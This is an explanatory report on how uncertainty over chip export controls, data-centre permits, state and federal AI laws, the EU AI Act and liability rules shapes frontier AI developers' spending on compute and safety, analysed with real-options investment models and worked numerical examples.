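# How regulatory uncertainty affects frontier AI compute and safety investment

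## What developers spend on and which rules are unsettled

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They spend money on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power used to train and run those models. They also pay for safety work, which ranges from testing a model for dangerous abilities to guarding it against theft. Governments have not yet settled many of the rules that will govern both kinds of spending.

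Regulatory uncertainty is doubt about which rules will apply, when they will apply, or how authorities will enforce them. It is different from strictness, because a company may fully understand a strict rule and still not know whether a milder one will ever take effect. Uncertainty can lead a company to delay an investment, rush to complete it before a rule takes effect, build elsewhere, or change what it buys.

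### Who decides, and what they buy

Developers often rent their computers, usually from a hyperscaler, a very large cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that builds data centres for itself and for others. Google is also a developer, since it trains frontier models itself. Neoclouds are smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Many of them borrow heavily to buy the chips, so their lenders also influence how much regulatory risk they take. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI announced plans in 2025 to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in new data centres, according to a guide to data-centre investment on Mondaq.

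A rule can affect an AI developer indirectly, through several other companies. Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus in Santa Teresa, New Mexico, will provide AI infrastructure for Oracle and OpenAI, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). A permit decision about such a site affects the builder first, and the developer only through what its suppliers can deliver. Contracts determine who pays for a new rule. Operators, hyperscalers and tenants use them to divide regulatory risk, as the Mondaq guide explains, but some duties can't be transferred. Where governments class data centres as critical infrastructure, for instance, the operator cannot pass its resilience and reporting duties to its tenants. Outsiders rarely see these contracts, so they usually can't tell whether a developer that shows no reaction to a new rule is indifferent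 to it or has paid a supplier to carry the risk.

A developer that needs capacity for its next few models could build a data centre and fill it with its own chips. This is capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets. It could also sign a compute commitment, a contract to buy or lease future capacity, which often requires it to pay even if it doesn't use that capacity. Or it could rent by the month. If a new rule in the second year prevents the developer from selling the planned models, it can stop paying for monthly rentals, but it would still have to find another use for a data centre it had built or pay what it owes under a compute commitment.

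Rented compute shows up mostly in the hyperscaler's capital expenditure, not the developer's, so a developer can report little capital expenditure while depending heavily on new data centres. Adding the developer's commitments to the hyperscaler's capital expenditure may count the same data centre twice.

Safety spending is the money, staff and compute that a company uses to find, prevent or contain harm from its models. Companies differ in what they count as safety spending because the same work can also serve product development. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the two models in its title rest on the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to general users with safeguards, and gave Mythos 5 a much more limited release with some of those safeguards lifted. The work on the safeguards prevented harm and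 also made a product that Anthropic could sell widely, so an accountant could reasonably book it as either safety or product development.

### Expected burden and uncertainty

A developer's expected burden is the average cost it expects from future rules, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Expected burden and uncertainty can move in opposite directions, although people often confuse them.

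A hypothetical rule has probability p of passing, and would cost a developer $10 million if it passed and nothing if it did not. The expected cost is 10p million dollars. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely outcomes spread around their average, is 10√(p(1 − p)) million dollars.

- At p = 0.1 the expected cost is 1 and the standard deviation is 3.
- At p = 0.5 both are 5, since the outcome will land 5 above the average or 5 below it.
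- At p = 0.9 the expected cost is 9, but the standard deviation is back to 3.

When a rule's probability of passing rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected burden rises by 4 and the uncertainty, measured by the standard deviation, falls by 2. If the developer then cuts its investment, the higher burden is probably the cause. Below 0.5, burden and uncertainty both rise with the probability, so either could cause a fall in investment. The standard deviation is the same at 0.1 and 0.9, but a company would prepare quite differently for each, because the surprise at 0.1 would be the rule passing and at 0.9 it would be the rule failing.

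Most bills start with a low probability of passing. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants one national AI standard, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025 and 131 enactments, or about 12%. That rate is a crude guide to any particular bill, and many of these bills have little to do with frontier models. Still, it suggests that news of growing support for a typical bill raises both the expected burden and the uncertainty, which makes the two hard to separate.

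Industry complaints can also blur the distinction between the cost of complying with rules and uncertainty about them. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that the association's chief executive, Matt Schruers, warned that states could define AI products differently, creating uncertainty for developers. But if all fifty states published different definitions and kept them, developers would face high compliance costs and very little uncertainty. The uncertainty is about which definitions states will adopt and which of those will survive.

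### Four kinds of doubt

The example above has only one unknown, whether the rule passes. Federal pre-emption of state law in the United States is still at that stage. The main attempts so far are an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends, it must start again in the next one, and Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the bill, may go ahead without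 her Republican partner, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Rules can remain unsettled even after a law passes. Colorado enacted an AI law in 2024, and both Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it. The state replaced it with a lighter, notice-based law in May 2026, before any court had ruled.

Developers are also unsure what the rules will require. In November Trahan released an outline of a rewritten FRONTIER Act under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, but she has not released the full text, so developers cannot tell which state audit or reporting duties to budget for. Finished text can also leave gaps. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list questions that any threshold based on training compute has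 to answer: whether the compute that generates synthetic training data counts, whether the repeated part of a training run counts twice if the run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. They expect different states to answer differently, so one state's law might cover a model that another's leaves out.

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer rules that apply to large companies instead of particular models, so they have a reason to emphasize these problems, but the problems are real. Their alternative bears directly on investment because a company's annual spending on AI research or compute might determine whether the law applied to it.

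Uncertainty about what a rule will require adds to uncertainty about whether it will pass. Suppose the rule, if it passes, will cost either 5 or 15 with equal odds, so the average cost on passage is still 10. At p = 0.5, the standard deviation is about 6.1, compared with 5 when the cost is known to be 10. After the rule passes, the standard deviation is still 5, whereas with a known cost it would drop to zero. Passing a vague law therefore leaves much of the uncertainty unresolved.

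Compliance deadlines can also change after a rule's content is known. The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed its duties for high-risk systems. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. High-risk uses include hiring, education and critical infrastructure, so these dates matter to frontier developers mainly when they or their customers build products for those uses. A postponement lowers the present cost of compliance, but it also gives companies a reason to wonder whether the dates will change again.

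Enforcement is the last of the four, and US chip controls are the clearest examples. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not remove most of the rule from the regulations until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). During those eighteen months, companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

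The rule that replaced it created uncertainty about past business. Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips had been renting time on them in other countries. BIS now says its 2023 controls already covered some of these arrangements. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes that position as retroactive. The agency had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it had also lobbied for a bill to give it authority over remote access, which has not become law. BIS (2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop companies from circumventing "existing restrictions". A data-centre company that relied on the old advice now has to guess whether BIS will penalise it for past business, and whether a court would allow the penalty.

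### The main open rules in December 2026

The November chip rule, now in force, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows the site will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except when the recipient has US headquarters or a US parent. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where the exception covers only pre-approved entities. Data centres that already serve the restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, which by a simple count ends on 17 February 2027. Congress may go further, since the House leaders of both parties have backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence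 bill.

The situation for models is nearly the opposite, with little standing regulation but a recent precedent for sudden government action. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic said that the US government had directed it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company switched off both models for all customers. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The November rule then removed the Diffusion Rule's control on exporting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The regulations don't specify what would prompt another directive.

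Data-centre permits depend on states and localities, several of which have imposed or promised pauses. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) describes New York's one-year moratorium. Texas lifted its permit pause on 17 November, but the governor-elect has pledged another from 19 January, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026). Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether local moratoria are valid, because courts have decided few cases on them.

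Liability law determines who pays when a model causes harm, and so how much it is worth spending on prevention. A new EU directive applies strict liability to software and AI products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so a claimant must show a defect, damage and a link between them, but not carelessness. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers and that only natural persons can bring claims. National adoption of the directive is well advanced in Germany but at an early stage in Spain, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The EU withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist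 allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are split over reviving such rules.

| Decision | Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Still open | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where to put chips, and whom to rent them to | US chip export controls | In force since 19 November; comments close 19 January 2027 | Legal authority; treatment of past rentals; stricter terms from Congress | Morrison Foerster; WilmerHale; Lau and colleagues |
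| Which models to release, and to whom | US model export controls | June directive lifted; control on weights gone | Whether and when another directive comes | Miller; Holland & Knight |
| Where and when to build | State data-centre permits | New York pause announced in July; Texas permits moving again, large grid connections still on hold | New pauses pledged in Texas and New Mexico; their length | Long and Webb; Rystad Energy; KRWG |
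| Which audits and safety reports to fund | US state laws and federal pre-emption | No comprehensive federal law; FRONTIER Act under revision | Which state duties survive | Keith; Broadband Breakfast |
| When to pay for EU high-risk compliance | EU AI Act | Deadlines now 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Whether the dates hold | Mondaq |
| How much to spend on preventing and insuring against harm | Liability law | EU strict liability from 9 December; UK consultation until 14 January 2027 | National adoption; new EU liability rules; UK legislation | Legal 500; Stanciuc |

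## Why uncertainty can delay compute investment

A developer planning a data centre while a rule is still undecided can usually build at once or wait for the decision. If the developer could not recover its money after building, waiting has value because it lets the developer learn more before committing. Economists call this the option value of waiting. Bernanke (1983), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, argued that firms weigh the extra returns from committing early against the information they gain by waiting. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) is the standard textbook on the theory.

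### One data centre, two possible rules

Suppose a data centre costs 10 units. In a year, Congress will choose either a lenient regime or a strict one, both equally likely. The data centre's lifetime earnings would be worth 12 under the lenient regime and 10 under the strict one. The developer discounts at 10% a year, so 1.10 next year is worth 1 today.

If the developer builds now, it pays 10 for an average value of 11, a gain of 1. If it waits a year, it builds only under the lenient regime, where it gains 2. With a 50% chance of that regime and a 10% discount rate, waiting is worth 0.5 × 2 ÷ 1.1 = 0.91 today, so the developer should build now.

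If the two values are further apart, at 16 and 6, the average is still 11, so building now still yields 1. Waiting yields 0.5 × 6 ÷ 1.1 = 2.73, because the developer keeps the chance of a gain of 6 and avoids building under the strict regime. The expected burden of regulation is the same in both cases, so they differ only in uncertainty.

The project would pass an ordinary appraisal both times, since it is worth more than it costs. In the 1980 working-paper version of the article, Bernanke warns against relying on that test for investments a firm can't undo. It may be right to start a project with a small positive value today but delay one with a much larger value.

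### Why the good outcome hardly matters

Under Bernanke's rule, a firm should invest when the cost of delay exceeds the expected loss from a mistaken investment, which is the probability that the firm will regret investing multiplied by the size of the mistake.

In the example, waiting costs the developer about 0.09, because it receives its average profit of 1 a year later. With values of 12 and 10, the developer breaks even under the strict regime. Waiting would not spare it a loss, so even this small cost is enough reason to build now. With values of 16 and 6, it loses 4 under the strict regime. Avoiding a one-in-two chance of that loss is worth 1.82 after discounting for a year. Subtracting the 0.09 cost of delay leaves 1.73, which is how much more the developer gains by waiting than by building now.

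The good outcome has little effect on the choice between building now and waiting, because the developer builds under the lenient regime either way. In Bernanke's model, where the only cost of delay is a rise in construction costs, good outcomes have no effect at all. Here they have a slight effect, since a larger profit is more costly to postpone. But if the data centre is worth 6 under the strict regime, it would have to be worth 54 under the lenient one for building now to be as good as waiting. Bad outcomes matter far more. With the average value held at 11, a loss of just 0.2 under the strict regime makes the developer indifferent between building now and waiting.

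*More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* makes the related point that the threshold at which firms invest can stay the same if the only profits that change are already high enough. So a builder deciding whether to delay building in a particular state should care a good deal about the chance of a moratorium and very little about the chance of faster permits. Bernanke's result also holds for investors who are indifferent to risk or who like it.

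Companies often build data centres in phases, and can start with the part that would be profitable under either regime. Bernanke shows that uncertainty then leads a firm to build less at first. Pindyck models how much capacity a firm should install, and likewise finds that moderate uncertainty makes the best capacity much smaller than it would be if the firm could reverse its investment. An outsider might see only a modest first phase and not notice any delay.

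A company also often has to choose between places or kinds of equipment. Bernanke imagines an energy-importing country whose suppliers have just formed a cartel that may not last. Investors can buy energy-using or energy-saving equipment, but can't convert one into the other. Investment can collapse even though buying equipment looks better than leaving resources idle in every period. A cloud company choosing between Malaysia and the United States is in a similar position while the Bureau of Industry and Security may still revise its chip licences. Both sites might be profitable, but the company could still do better by waiting to see which is more so.

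### Waiting has to bring an answer

Bernanke points out that a firm has no reason to wait if nobody expects the uncertainty to shrink soon. Suppose the data centre worth 16 or 6 also loses 15% of its value with each year of delay. If the developer will find out in one year which value applies, waiting is worth 1.64, which still beats the 1 from building now. If finding out takes two years, waiting is worth only 0.64, so the developer should build now.

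The rules still unsettled in December 2026 differ a lot in whether waiting will resolve the uncertainty. A builder in Texas will know within weeks whether the permit pause pledged for January happens. Nobody can say when, or whether, another directive like the one Anthropic received in June will come. That possibility may still make compute a worse investment, but developers have no date to wait for.

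Waiting is also more valuable when the next piece of news could change an investor's estimates more. Bernanke compares an investor's beliefs to an urn of black and white marbles, in which the share of white marbles is the investor's estimate of the chance of a good result. Each new observation adds one marble. If the urn holds one white and one black, another white marble raises the estimate from 50% to 67%. If it holds fifty of each, the estimate barely changes. There have been few court cases on local data-centre moratoria so far, so builders have more reason to wait for the next ruling, which could change their estimates considerably.

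Uncertainty about what AI will be able to do works differently. *GATE* (2025), a model by the research organisation Epoch AI of how AI investment could affect the world economy, has an optional setting for uncertainty about automation, but not about regulation. In this setting, an imaginary planner chooses investment for the whole economy without knowing what share of work AI can do with a given amount of compute. The planner starts with several possible curves relating the two. These are identical up to a point, after which all but one level off short of full automation. As training runs grow, the planner discards the curves that no longer fit and revises the plan.

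Epoch AI expects this doubt to reduce or delay investment, partly because the planner in its GATE model is risk-averse. But the planner learns only by training larger models, so investing less also delays that learning. A developer waiting for Congress will learn the outcome whether or not it builds. The slowdown in GATE is therefore a poor guide to even the rough size of regulatory uncertainty's effect.

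### How far value must exceed cost

In the two-regime example, all the uncertainty is resolved at a single moment. In practice, news about demand, technology and rules keeps arriving, and a firm has to decide how valuable a project must look before it invests. *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment* (Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal, 1997) treats this as a trade-off between the size of the gain and its timing. If the firm holds out for a higher value, it makes more profit when it invests, but it will probably have to wait longer.

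If the project's value moves randomly in percentage terms, the firm should invest once that value reaches

V* = β/(β − 1) × C

where β is the positive root of

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0.

V* is the project value that triggers investment, and C is the cost of investing. σ is the volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in the project's value. r is the discount rate. δ is the cost of waiting, as a share of the project's value per year. β measures how quickly the present value of a future gain falls as the firm raises V*.

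If r = 5%, σ = 40% and δ = 5%, the equation becomes 0.08β(β − 1) − 0.05 = 0, so β is about 1.44 and β/(β − 1) is about 3.3. The developer should therefore wait until a data centre that costs 10 has an estimated value of about 33.

The high threshold reflects a trade-off between a larger profit and a longer wait. In Dixit and colleagues' formula, a dollar received when the data centre's value first reaches V is worth (V₀/V)^β today, where V₀ is the current value. If the data centre is worth 10 now, a plan to build when it reaches 20 is worth 3.7 today. Building at 33 raises the plan's value to 4.1, but building at 50 lowers it to 4.0 because the longer wait outweighs the extra profit.

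The multiple depends heavily on δ. With δ = 30% and the other numbers unchanged, β is about 4.3 and the multiple falls to 1.3.

| Volatility (σ) | Waiting costs 5% a year | Waiting costs 15% a year | Waiting costs 30% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 40% | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 60% | 5.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

*Value at which a firm should invest, as a multiple of cost, with r = 5%.*

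These multiples reflect all uncertainty about the project, not just regulatory uncertainty. Suppose demand and technology alone produce a volatility of 40%, and regulation adds an independent 20%. The squares of independent volatilities add, so the total is about 45%. The multiple then rises from 3.3 to 3.7 if waiting costs 5% a year, but only from 1.31 to 1.38 if waiting costs 30%. With these hypothetical but not unreasonable numbers, regulatory uncertainty has a small effect on a project that loses value quickly.

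The formula also assumes that a project's value changes through continual small shocks, but a vote or court ruling can change it overnight. The formula is better for identifying which quantities matter than for setting a target for a particular site.

### What it costs to wait with chips that age fast

Chips lose value quickly as better ones arrive. This may imply a high δ, depending on whether the developer already has the chips.

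Suppose, for illustration, that a chip earns steadily for four years before newer chips displace it. A developer that owns the chip and leaves it in a warehouse for a year loses about a quarter of the chip's lifetime earnings. Adding the 5% that the money could have earned elsewhere brings δ to about 30%. The same applies to chips that a contract obliges the developer to accept.

A developer that hasn't ordered chips yet, by contrast, can wait a year and buy newer ones that do more work per dollar. It gives up a year of profit but none of the hardware's useful life, so δ could be well below 30%. In that case, fast ageing is partly a reason to wait.

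*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of delay. It values an idle chip at $2.40 an hour, the market rent for an Nvidia H100, because the owner could rent the chip out at that price. At that rate, a site with 100,000 idle chips loses about $2.1 billion a year in potential rent. The paper also tests rents from $1 to $4 an hour, which give annual losses of $0.9 billion to $3.5 billion.

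Market rent is a good measure of the cost of waiting for chips that a company already owns. It overstates the cost for a company that has not yet bought any, because that company still has the purchase money. Newkirk and colleagues note that it may understate the cost for a developer that uses all its chips to train its own models, since that work could be worth much more than the rent.

Even so, their results suggest that it is worth paying more for electricity to get it sooner. They compare a grid connection with private power plants across the continental United States. Once they count the lost computing time, solar panels and batteries wired directly to the data centre are the cheapest option in 85% of locations. Such a plant rarely supplies the cheapest electricity, but it takes two years to build, while the wait for a grid connection exceeds five years in some regions. At the typical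 site, a chip-hour has to be worth only $1.61 for the faster plant to be the better choice. These costs come from a model rather than from companies' actual decisions, but a company facing similar costs would not leave its chips idle for a year to find out whether a bill passes.

Land and buildings age far more slowly, so a δ near 5% is more plausible for an empty site. A complete data centre falls in between, and its δ can be higher if rivals build first. A fairly natural compromise is for the developer to use the chips it already has quickly and commit to new sites more slowly.

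### What a developer can get back

The examples so far assume that a developer facing a bad rule has to keep the data centre and accept its lower value. Often the developer could sell or reuse part of it. Irreversibility is the share of an investment that the owner can't recover through sale or reuse.

In the example with values of 16 and 6, the developer would have to recover nearly all of its spending, about 9.5 of 10 in today's money, for building now to be better than waiting. If a year's delay also cut the lenient value from 16 to 14, recovering 7.6 would be enough. Resale therefore matters most when delay also reduces the project's value. Chips that a developer already owns meet both conditions, because they can be resold and lose value during a delay.

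In *A Unified Model of Investment Under Uncertainty*, Abel and Eberly allow equipment's resale price to differ from its purchase price. A firm buys when equipment is worth more to it than an upper threshold, sells when it is worth less than a lower one, and does nothing in between. A wider gap between the two prices widens the range in which the firm does nothing.

Chips are the part of a data centre whose cost is easiest to recover, because an owner can sell them, rent them out by the hour or move them to another state. How much the owner recovers depends on the rule as well as the chip. If one county bans new data centres, the market price of chips hardly moves. If a national rule makes frontier training much less profitable, many owners may want to sell at once, and the most likely buyers will face the same drop in profits. The export licences now needed for much of Southeast Asia also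 shrink the market.

Money spent on a site is much harder to recover. If a state turns hostile, the owner can sell the site but can't move it, and buyers will pay less because they can't move it either. The grid connection has value only at that site, and a developer who abandons it may have to join a new queue elsewhere, losing years as well as money. A rule that restricts only the training of frontier models would reduce the site's value much less than a moratorium on operating data centres, because the building and power supply could still run ordinary cloud services or existing AI models.

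On-site power equipment varies in how long it commits a developer to a site. Newkirk and colleagues report waiting lists of four to seven years for new gas turbines, so a company that wanted to sell one would probably find a buyer. They assume that solar panels last 25 years, or several generations of chips, so a developer that buys panels is exposed to changes in the rules at that site for much longer than it is with its chips.

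A developer that rents compute by the month avoids most of the risk of being locked in, but the data centre's owner still bears it. A developer can get out of a compute commitment more easily if the contract lets it sublet the capacity. Once a training run ends, the developer can't recover the money spent on it. If a rule then blocks the model's release, the developer can still use the model internally or wait for the rule to change.

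### More expensive finance

Uncertainty can also discourage investment by making it more expensive to raise money. *Political Uncertainty and Risk Premia* (Pastor and Veronesi, 2011) models a government that will decide on a known date whether to keep its current policy or adopt one of several alternatives. Investors don't know which alternatives would be politically damaging. They learn more from debates and negotiations, and this news moves all share prices together. Since investors can't diversify away a risk that affects every company, they demand a higher return for holding shares.

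With the numbers that Pastor and Veronesi choose, political news adds about 3 percentage points a year to the required return when the economy is weak. The figure is 0.8 points if the alternative policies resemble each other, and 7 points if they differ widely. In a strong economy, the effect is close to zero because investors expect the government to keep a policy that seems to be working. Market prices offer some support for the basic idea. In *The Price of Political Uncertainty*, Kelly, Pastor and Veronesi find that stock options, which can protect investors against falling prices, tend to cost more when they span national elections or global summits.

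In the model, the political premium depends on the chance that policy will change. More capable AI systems may make governments more likely to act, so it is hard to defend a literal reading in which the AI industry has almost no premium because it is booming. However, the premium may be smaller than the model implies, because the model assumes that policies affect every company. Shareholders can partly avoid the risk of a rule for a handful of frontier developers by owning other companies as well. Lenders to neoclouds have less protection. They lose money if a new rule leaves the borrower's chips idle, and earn nothing extra if the rules turn out to be lenient.

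A higher required return reduces the value of long-lived assets most. If the discount rate rises from 10% to 13%, an asset that earns the same amount every year loses about 6% of its value if it lasts four years and about 19% if it lasts 25. If a four-year project and a 25-year project were each worth 11 at the lower rate, their values would fall to 10.3 and 8.9. At a cost of 10 each, only the four-year project would still be worth building.

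Regulatory uncertainty can raise a developer's borrowing costs even when there is no set date for it to end. Lenders can charge every year for the risk of another sudden directive.

### Terms that tighten after building

A government may offer generous terms to attract a data centre, then tighten them once the developer has built it and has less bargaining power. The economist Raymond Vernon described this pattern in foreign-owned mines and oil fields and called it the obsolescing bargain.

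Suppose a state promises terms that make a data centre worth 12. The developer spends 10 on it and could recover only 4 by leaving. The state can then raise taxes or electricity charges until the data centre is worth just over 4, and the developer will still be better off staying. If the developer expects this, it will turn down the project, even though it looks profitable on the promised terms.

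Newkirk and colleagues cite a Virginia legislature report which found that new infrastructure for data centres could add $37 a month to a typical household's electricity bill. Officials who answer to those households may want to shift the cost onto data centres that can no longer leave.

Waiting does little to protect a developer from tighter terms, because the government is tempted to tighten them only after the developer has built. The developer would do better to secure the terms in a binding contract, build in stages, or put more of its money into chips it can move. If the developer is certain that the terms will worsen, it faces a higher expected burden rather than uncertainty.

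Data centres have one advantage over mines. Their owners have to replace the chips every few years, so a state that wants the next generation of chips has a reason to keep its promises. That reason is weaker where politicians have campaigned on moratoria, since they may be happy for the new chips to go elsewhere.

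## Why developers may commit to compute before the rules settle

In the wide version of the two-regime example, a data centre costs 10 and will be worth 16 under lenient rules or 6 under strict ones. On average, building now gains 1 and waiting a year gains 2.73. The developer should therefore wait if a data centre built a year later would still be worth 16 under lenient rules, but in a fast-moving industry it would probably be worth less.

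### How much a delay has to cost

Suppose a year's delay destroys a share d of the value under the lenient regime. The delay costs nothing under the strict regime, because a developer that has waited won't build there. Waiting is then worth

0.5 × (16 × (1 − d) − 10) ÷ 1.1.

Building now is worth 1. Waiting is worth the same when 16 × (1 − d) = 12.2, where d is the share of the lenient value of 16 that the developer loses by waiting. This gives a d of 23.75%, a loss of 3.8. If waiting would lose more than that, the developer should build before it knows which rule it will face.

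Ageing alone barely meets this threshold for chips that a developer already owns and would have to store for a year. If the developer hasn't ordered the chips yet, something else would have to make the delay expensive.

The 24% also depends on how likely strict rules are. If the chance is 30%, building now gains 3 on average, and a delay that destroys 8% of the lenient value is enough to justify building now. If the chance is 60%, building now gains nothing on average, and the delay would have to destroy 37.5% of the lenient value, which is the whole profit. A developer that thinks strict rules are unlikely may build early simply because its expected burden is low.

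### Rivals who build first

A developer that delays can lose customers to a competitor. Suppose two developers face the same choice between building a data centre now and building it next year. Under the lenient regime, each data centre is worth 16 if they build at the same time. If one developer builds first, it takes business worth 4 from the other, so its data centre is worth 20 and the other's is worth 12. Under the strict regime, each data centre is worth 6 regardless of who builds first.

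If both developers wait, each gains 2.73. But a developer that expects its rival to wait can gain 3 by building now, since its average value is then 13. If it expects its rival to build, it still does better by building, gaining 1 instead of 0.91. Each developer therefore builds regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both gain 1 instead of 2.73. If the first builder could win only 3 from its rival, both would do better to wait.

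*Strategic Growth Options* (Kulatilaka and Perotti, 1998) models a firm whose early investment lowers its later costs, which leads rivals to enter on a smaller scale or stay out. The firm's larger share is worth most when the market turns out to be big, so greater uncertainty can make early investment more attractive. This holds only if the advantage lasts and rivals scale back or stay out because of it.

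*Option Exercise Games* (Grenadier, 2002) models several identical firms that add capacity over time. Each additional competitor lowers the value of waiting, and with many competitors that value almost disappears. Back and Paulsen later pointed out that Grenadier's firms can't respond to each other's moves. They found an equilibrium for firms that can respond, in which waiting has no value and firms invest as soon as a project covers its cost. Frontier developers are few and quite different from each other, so neither result applies to them directly.

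Evidence is mixed on whether early capacity gives an AI developer a lasting advantage. Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together receive 86% of what businesses spend on language models through APIs (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). Anthropic's established business customers spent about nine times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. But many of them can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). Their freedom to leave weakens the case for building early to win them, but it also gives developers a good reason not to run short of capacity.

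Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for developers to improve their models more slowly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the company's prospectus as a statement that it won't slow down alone. That position is what the two-developer example predicts, since both gain if both wait but neither gains by waiting alone. It's also convenient for a company that wants to keep growing.

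### Long building times

If a data centre takes two years to build and the rule will be settled in one, a developer that starts now will have one year of building left when it learns the rule, while a developer that waits will have two.

Starting early is particularly attractive if the developer can abandon the project partway through. Suppose it pays 3 in the first year and 7 in the second, both in today's money. If the strict regime arrives, finishing would cost 7 but the completed site would be worth only 6, so the developer abandons it and loses 3. Starting now is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is better than waiting if a year's delay would reduce the lenient value by more than about 17%. If the first year costs only 1, perhaps for an option on land and a place in the grid queue, starting is worth 2.5 and the break-even reduction falls to about 3%.

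Bar-Ilan and Strange (1996) show in *Investment Lags* that when projects take a long time to complete, more uncertainty can lead firms to invest sooner. Their result requires that a firm can abandon a project that turns out badly, which limits its losses without reducing the benefit of being ready in good times.

Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If it had delayed an order by a year to see what Congress did, the capacity would have arrived 24 to 30 months after the original decision. But many of its contracts don't let it stop partway, so Bar-Ilan and Strange's argument fits its early spending on sites better than it fits its largest compute commitments.

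### Profits that rise faster than they fall

Uncertainty can also raise the average return on an investment. Walter Oi (1961) showed that a competitive firm can earn more on average when prices vary than when they are stable, because it expands output when prices are high and cuts back when they are low. For instance, if profit equals the square of the price, a steady price of 1 gives a profit of 1. If the price is instead equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the average price is still 1, but profit is either 0.25 or 2.25 and averages 1.25. Richard Hartman (1972) and Andrew Abel (1983) extended the argument to investment and found that more uncertainty can lead firms to install more capital.

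In the two-regime example, suppose the developer can respond to lenient rules by putting more staff and customers on the same machines, which raises the lenient value from 16 to 18. The gain from building now rises from 1 to 2, but the gain from waiting also rises, from 2.73 to 3.64, because a developer that waits can still benefit from the lenient regime. The break-even loss from delay falls from 24% to 20%, so the extra profit strengthens the case for building now but isn't enough by itself to justify it.

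Hartman and Abel reach their stronger result by assuming competitive firms with constant returns to scale. Under these assumptions, building today doesn't reduce what a firm would earn by building more tomorrow, so the firm gives up nothing by building early. Ricardo Caballero showed in 1991 that when a firm has market power and can't easily reverse its investment, greater uncertainty can reduce investment instead.

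Anthropic has some of the flexibility that the argument depends on. It manages its chips as one pool and moves them between training, research and serving customers. If a rule blocked the release of a new model, Anthropic could use the training chips to serve customers of its existing models. But it couldn't cut its fixed payments, so its losses in a bad year could be as large as its gains in a good one.

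### Buying ahead of a rule

Some rules apply only to new purchases or new sites, so a developer that builds before they take effect may be exempt. In the example, if a delay did no other harm, building now would match waiting if the exemption raised the data centre's value under the strict regime from 6 to about 9.5. If the exemption raised it to 12, building now would gain 4.

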